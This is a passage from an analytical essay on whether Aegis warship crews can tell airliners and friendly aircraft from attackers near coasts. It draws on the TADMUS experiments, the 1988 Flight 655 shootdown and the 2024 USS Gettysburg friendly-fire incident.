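There is less evidence on training. Johnston, Paris and Smith, who worked at Navy research centres, write that in its first seven years TADMUS was highly successful in showing the separate effects of training and of decision aids on combat teams. They were planning the programme's last phase, so they had some reason to describe it favourably. An effect on combat teams might also reflect better communication or faster reactions rather than better recognition of airliners.

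### When a list of options changed officers' orders

One of the TADMUS displays listed possible responses to an aircraft to remind officers of their options. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, tested whether the choice of options listed affected what officers ordered. He showed 16 Navy officers printed snapshots from an imagined period of tension in the Persian Gulf. Five showed aircraft labelled "assumed commercial" (two airliners and three helicopters) and three showed aircraft labelled "assumed enemy". All eight aircraft were behaving somewhat provocatively. The officers had up to 15 seconds to give an order and also rated how threatening each aircraft was.

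Every officer saw the same aircraft with three versions of the list. The first showed the same full set of steps for every aircraft, from monitoring to preparing to fire. The second was tailored to the aircraft, so for one assumed to be commercial it showed only the five mildest steps. The third showed all the steps and marked in colour those that suited the aircraft.

The officers tended to give the orders that were on the list in front of them. They treated aircraft assumed to be commercial more mildly with the tailored list than with the full one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. The coloured list gave results closer to those of the full list. Experienced officers were as easily influenced as the others. The tailored lists did not change how threatening the officers thought the aircraft were.

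Part of the effect comes from the scoring, because all five steps on the short list counted as zero for aggressiveness. But the officers could order something else, and St. John expected that the experienced ones might.

Of these experiments, this one best supports the version of the mismatch claim that blames procedures. Experts had based the full list on battle orders from Navy ships. When officers used it, they took stronger action against aircraft they believed to be commercial than their own threat assessment seemed to require. A ship could therefore treat airliners too aggressively even if its crew identified them correctly.

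St. John's experiment did not test the effect of the May 1988 order, under which ships labelled every aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy", because each aircraft kept the same label throughout. To measure that effect, he would have had to show the same aircraft to some officers as an assumed enemy and to others as unknown.

### The missing comparison with the open ocean

A fair comparison between the two settings would need an airliner in both. If the open-ocean scenario contained only attackers, no crew could wrongly shoot anything down there, and the coast would look more dangerous even if crews judged contacts equally well in both. Both scenarios would also need the same number of contacts, so that researchers could separate the effect of the setting from the effect of a heavier workload. Another version could add a friendly fighter near the coast to find out how much of the difficulty came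 from the absence of carrier aircraft.

Wrongful shots are rare, so the experiment would also have to be large. If crews wrongly fired on the airliner in 2% of open-ocean runs and 10% of coastal ones, the researchers would need roughly 140 runs in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two TADMUS experiments with full scenarios had 24 and 32 runs in total.

An easier test would ask officers to rate how threatening the same airliner seemed in each setting. Every officer would give a rating, whereas few would fire. St. John's printed snapshots and seven-point scale would be enough. The ratings would show whether the setting changed what officers believed about an aircraft, though his results suggest that officers' orders might not follow their ratings.

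## Redesign and service in coastal waters since 1988

After 1988 the Navy kept sending Aegis ships to hostile coasts and changing their equipment, training and orders. Those changes are some evidence of what it thought the ships had lacked, though it also had to replace old computers and counter new enemy missiles. A change can improve detection (knowing where an aircraft is) or identification (knowing what it is). *Vincennes* detected Flight 655 as it left the runway, so better detection alone would not have saved the airliner.

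### Radios, screens, training and radar

The quickest change was to the radio warnings, which General Crist's command had reworded by the time he reviewed Fogarty's findings. A clearer warning helps a ship identify an aircraft only if the pilot hears it and answers.

A ship that listened to air traffic controllers would depend less on the pilot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ship tuned to the right channel would hear 95% of the airliners leaving a nearby airport, and that attackers never talk to the controllers. Silence would then be 20 times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner. It would be as strong a cue as a missing encrypted IFF reply in the earlier example and, unlike IFF, would separate enemies from airliners. A second civil-band radio would have let a ship listen without giving up the distress frequency, but the number of ships that later gained one is uncertain.

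The clearer altitude display that Fogarty and Crowe wanted, and that the TADMUS researchers designed, would help crews identify aircraft rather than detect them. According to *Aegis Modernization Program*, DOT&E's annual chapter on the system, the Navy now updates Aegis hardware and software every four years, so crews have presumably used several generations of screens since 1988.

Training can help identification directly. By paying for TADMUS, the Navy acknowledged that officers' judgement needed attention as well as their equipment.

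In September 1992 the Navy and the Marine Corps published *...From the Sea*, a short strategy paper that shifted their focus from fighting the Soviet fleet on the open ocean to operating along coasts. It warned that friends, enemies and neutrals would crowd the same water and airspace there, making identification very difficult. The published requirements for Aegis do not mention this problem, so the paper marked a change in what the Navy expected its ships to face. It did not change any equipment, however, and the collapse of the Soviet Union explains its timing better than Flight 655 does.

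The Navy built a new version of the Aegis radar, SPY-1D(V), specially for coastal waters and called it the littoral warfare radar. Near land, echoes from hills, waves and rain can hide a small missile flying low, and the new version is better at picking out such a target. Destroyers began to carry it in the 2000s. It improves detection, but it helps the crew identify a target only by giving them more time.

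Small boats near the coast, like those that had drawn *Vincennes* under the air route in 1988, also remained a problem. In its chapter for fiscal year 2009, DOT&E judged that destroyers with one recent version of Aegis had "limited effectiveness" against fast surface threats in coastal waters.

### From the Gulf War to the Red Sea

Several Aegis cruisers operated in the Gulf during the 1991 war against Iraq, and none shot down an airliner. This was a fairly easy test of identification, because the coalition had plenty of fighters in the air and most airlines presumably stayed away from the fighting. In the best-known missile engagement at sea, the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, which did not have Aegis, shot down a Silkworm flying towards the American battleship *Missouri*. Iraqi mines, a coastal danger that air defence systems cannot counter, damaged the Aegis cruiser *Princeton*.

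Service in the Red Sea was much harder. In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen with Iranian support, began attacking merchant ships and the warships that protected them. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites a chart in a Navy investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces between October 2023 and December 2024, or about one every two days. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy officer said more than 30 American surface warships were involved. Fortune (2024) reported that the attacks sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, and the Navy described one carrier's deployment there as its most intense combat since the Second World War.

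Crews often could not tell what an attacker was aiming at. In November 2023 the Pentagon concluded that a missile attack near the destroyer USS *Mason* had not been meant for her or for a commercial vessel (Correll, 2023, *Pentagon*). Two weeks later *Mason* shot down a drone that was heading towards her. Officials called this self-defence but were not sure that the ship was the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*). The doubt did not matter much, because a captain can act on weak evidence of intent when a mistake would destroy only an uncrewed drone.

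This fighting was closer to what Aegis was designed for than the Gulf was in 1988. Missiles and drones attacked ships, sometimes several at a time, and a carrier was often nearby. The neutral traffic the warships protected was mostly ships, which a radar crew is unlikely to mistake for cruise missiles. Long service beside merchant ships is therefore only limited evidence that crews would identify airliners correctly.

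### How *Gettysburg* came to fire on American jets

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two Standard Missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters as they prepared to land on the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released the 152-page report on 4 December 2025 with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out.

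*Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. She had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before the accident. Her officers took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that *Truman* launched that evening. The air wing's plan for defending the group did not reach every unit, and the officer responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved it.

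Link 16, the radio network over which American ships and aircraft share their positions, then failed for about three hours. The Houthis answered the air strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to hunt them. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

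As the jets came back, members of the cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. *Gettysburg* was recovering its helicopter, which required the crew to reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. When the two Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens, the crew labelled them "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles.

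The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and it destroyed the aircraft. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer monitoring the battle for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

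### What the IFF failure did to the evidence

According to TWZ, the cruiser's IFF system had failed intermittently in several ways during the deployment. At times it did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode that has replaced Mode IV. The sailors on duty that night did not know it was not working.

This ignorance was dangerous because IFF is only good at recognising friends. In the earlier example, 5% of friendly aircraft stayed silent, so silence was 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If the ship's own equipment also lost half of the replies it should display, 52.5% of friendly aircraft would appear silent, and silence would be only about 1.9 times as likely from an enemy.

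Suppose also that one in five unknown contacts near the carrier is an enemy and the rest are friends. Silence actually raises the chance that a contact is an enemy from 20% to about 32%. A crew that thinks the equipment is working will put the chance at 83%, and could fire at a friend despite reasoning well from what it knows.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a fuller account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the official findings came out. He wrote that the missile system automatically queries a target before launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If he is right, the fault would have defeated this safeguard as well as the crew's judgement.

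Eyer based his account partly on people he did not name. He claimed that software faults, which nobody had disclosed to the ship, held up three kinds of message that could have identified the jet:

- IFF replies
- position reports over Link 16
- reports from the sailors who identify aircraft by their radar signals.

The investigators did find faults in the IFF and in the Link 16 position reports. Other details are harder to confirm, including his claim that one operator had received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. He also called the engagement "inevitable", which does not fit his list of people who could have stopped it by speaking up.

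Eyer's description of the firing rule matters more for the mismatch claim. While the group was under attack, he wrote, its ships were to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Under the May 1988 order, crews had labelled aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy" but still had to judge their intent. Taken literally, the rule he describes is stricter, and it would have given an airliner no protection, because an airliner cannot send a friendly military code. Eyer also says that crews sort aircraft into hostile, neutral and friendly, so captains probably have orders for neutral aircraft that he left out.

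### Causes the two accidents share

| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft fired on** | An Iranian airliner | Two American fighters |
| **What the crew thought it was** | An attacking F-14 | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| **State of the equipment** | Radar and computers working, internal voice circuit overloaded | IFF and Link 16 faulty, radar coverage reduced until shortly before |
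| **Danger at the time** | A gun battle with small boats | Drone and missile attacks that night |
| **American aircraft nearby** | No fighter overhead | A carrier with its fighters and a radar aircraft |
| **People outside the ship who could have intervened** | Admiral Less and the captain of *Sides* | The carrier group's admiral and his staff |

Both crews had good reason to expect an attack, and both mistook an aircraft that was not attacking for one that was. In both cases other people had information that would have corrected the mistake. Investigators of the 2024 shootdown concluded that sailors across the carrier group had the information and the time to prevent it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Carlson had said much the same about the 1988 shootdown.

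The correct information did not reach the person making the decision. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes this partly to a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up about a mistake until somebody acts. But the officer on *Vincennes* who suspected the aircraft was an airliner did speak up, to no effect. Telling sailors to speak up may not be enough unless captains also learn to stop and check when someone does.

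Both captains depended on their teams to tell them what was in the air around them. The 2024 investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. Superiors also let both engagements go ahead. The admiral in 2024, unlike Less, was in the same group as the ship that fired, and the investigators thought he should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

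The main new cause in 2024 was faulty equipment, which hid the evidence that would have been most useful. In 1988 the Navy had found no fault in Aegis that contributed to the loss. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Task & Purpose that the IFF and Link 16 deficiencies meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly. The investigators still held the captain responsible. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes them as calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". A captain can be at fault for trusting equipment that his own crew knew to be unreliable, even if the Navy was also at fault for supplying it.

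The aircraft this time was friendly, and except for the nearby coast, *Gettysburg* was in nearly the situation the designers had planned for. The ship was defending a carrier against missiles, with friendly fighters and a radar aircraft overhead and no airliner involved. The same accident could have happened in mid-Atlantic, so it is poor evidence that coasts or civilian traffic cause misidentification. If anything, it weakens the claim that a supporting carrier group would have prevented the loss of Flight 655. A carrier group provides aircraft that can inspect a contact, but it also adds friendly aircraft that the ship must recognise.

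By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials said that the IFF problem was "across the board", so ships other than cruisers had been fighting with the same weakness. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. The software repairs improve the identification of friendly forces. Officials did not mention airliners when they described this work to reporters, which is understandable because the accident involved none.

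### What recent tests cover

About 15 months before the shootdown, OPTEVFOR had tested Aegis aboard *Gettysburg* herself. DOT&E's chapter for 2023 describes exercises in which the crew tracked manned aircraft and simulated engagements against them. It also describes firing and tracking exercises against craft that stood in for fast attack boats. The Navy therefore had what it needed for the test that was missing in the 1980s, one with ordinary aircraft and no missiles in the air. But the chapter describes the aircraft only as targets and mentions none that played an airliner or a friendly aircraft returning to the carrier.

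Tests on other ships that year used drones and substitutes for anti-ship missiles, with some live firings. These tests were more varied than the 1984 trials off Puerto Rico, and DOT&E approved the individual test plans and sent observers. But in 2022 and 2023 DOT&E warned that the testing might prove inadequate because the Navy had not submitted an overall test plan for approval. The office needed that plan to ensure the programme got enough ships, targets and missiles.

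The Navy dealt with that complaint the following year, when DOT&E listed the plan as approved. Approval does not show that the tests were realistic or that the crews did well. In March 2025 DOT&E issued a classified early report on one newer version of Aegis. Testing continued that year aboard the cruiser USS *Chosin*, according to DOT&E's 2025 chapter, and the Navy planned to update the overall plan again in 2026.

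In 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 DOT&E reported or repeated concerns about the hardware reliability and software stability of both the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis Display System. In August 2023 radar problems stopped the Navy from completing a test aboard the destroyer USS *Preble*. The faults in the display system bear on the recommendations of 1988, because better graphics help a crew in a crisis only if the screens keep working. In 1988 the Navy's strongest argument in defence of the equipment had been its reliability.

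The Navy has also sent new versions to sea before it finished testing them. In 2022 DOT&E reported that the Navy intended to do so with a version of Aegis it was testing on destroyers. GAO had criticised the same practice in 1983. The version tested aboard *Gettysburg* in 2023 was a different one, so these reports do not show that early release caused the accident in the Red Sea.

Defence against a raid remains the hardest thing to test. Today's requirements include a "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that a ship destroys every missile in an attack on it. This is close to what Farris and Hunt were calculating in 1981, and an advance on the test plans of the 1980s, which set no numerical standard. But firing enough missiles to measure this would be too expensive, so the Navy needs a simulation that testers can trust. In 2023 DOT&E found that the simulation for the version of Aegis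 then under test could not assess a ship's self-defence from start to finish. The Navy did not expect the simulation to be approved for every kind of mission before 2027.

If testers still struggle to measure the danger Aegis was built to counter, it is not surprising that their public reports contain little about neutral aircraft. However, they could add neutral aircraft to an exercise without simulating a whole raid.

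### Whether the Navy has solved the problem

No Aegis ship has shot down a second airliner in the 38 years since Flight 655. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of going 38 years without another shootdown would be about 2%, so the risk was probably lower. At 5% a year, the chance would still be about 14%. The record is therefore consistent with a risk of one airliner every 20 years, and does not show that the problem has been solved. The calculation also treats all years alike, although in most of them few Aegis crews fought near airliners.

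The record since the *Gettysburg* accident is also mildly encouraging. In 2025 the *Truman* group fought for 52 days without a break, and the four investigations the Navy released into accidents on that deployment include no other mistaken shot at an aircraft. By then a new captain had taken command of *Gettysburg*, and crews knew about the December accident. Their memory of it may explain the improvement as much as better software does.

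Near misses are harder to count. The military's first statement about the accident mentioned only the aircraft that *Gettysburg* had shot down. It did not officially describe the near miss and the third jet until the investigation was released almost a year later. The military would have even less reason to announce that a ship had tracked a friendly aircraft as an enemy and then held fire, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that crews seldom make such mistakes.

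Other forces have made similar mistakes without Aegis. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone it had misidentified, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. During the American war with Iran in March 2026, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down three American F-15s by mistake, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The crews all survived.

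These cases suggest that some of the danger comes from air defence in a crowded war zone, whatever system a force uses. The Kuwaiti case also weakens Denny Smith's argument that a fighter pilot is the only certain means of identification. It is unclear from the report whether the pilot saw the aircraft before firing, but sending a fighter evidently does not guarantee a visual check.

Fighters can still help. In early February 2026, before that war began, an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone flying towards the carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*. CBS News' *U.S. fired at Iranian vessel that approached aircraft carrier, officials say* describes the incident and places eight guided-missile destroyers in the Arabian Sea weeks later. Unlike *Vincennes*, the carrier group could deal with an ambiguous contact without relying on a ship's missiles.

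The long record suggests that the Navy can manage Aegis near a coast, at least when a carrier is close and most neutral traffic is ships rather than aircraft. The *Gettysburg* case shows that misidentification is still possible in those conditions, but it points more to faulty equipment and poor teamwork than to Aegis being unsuited to coastal waters. Both provide little evidence of how a cruiser would perform without fighters overhead while fighting small boats beneath the route of an airliner that has just taken off. That combination is rare, but a crew facing it would still need a way to recognise an aircraft that cannot identify itself as a friend.
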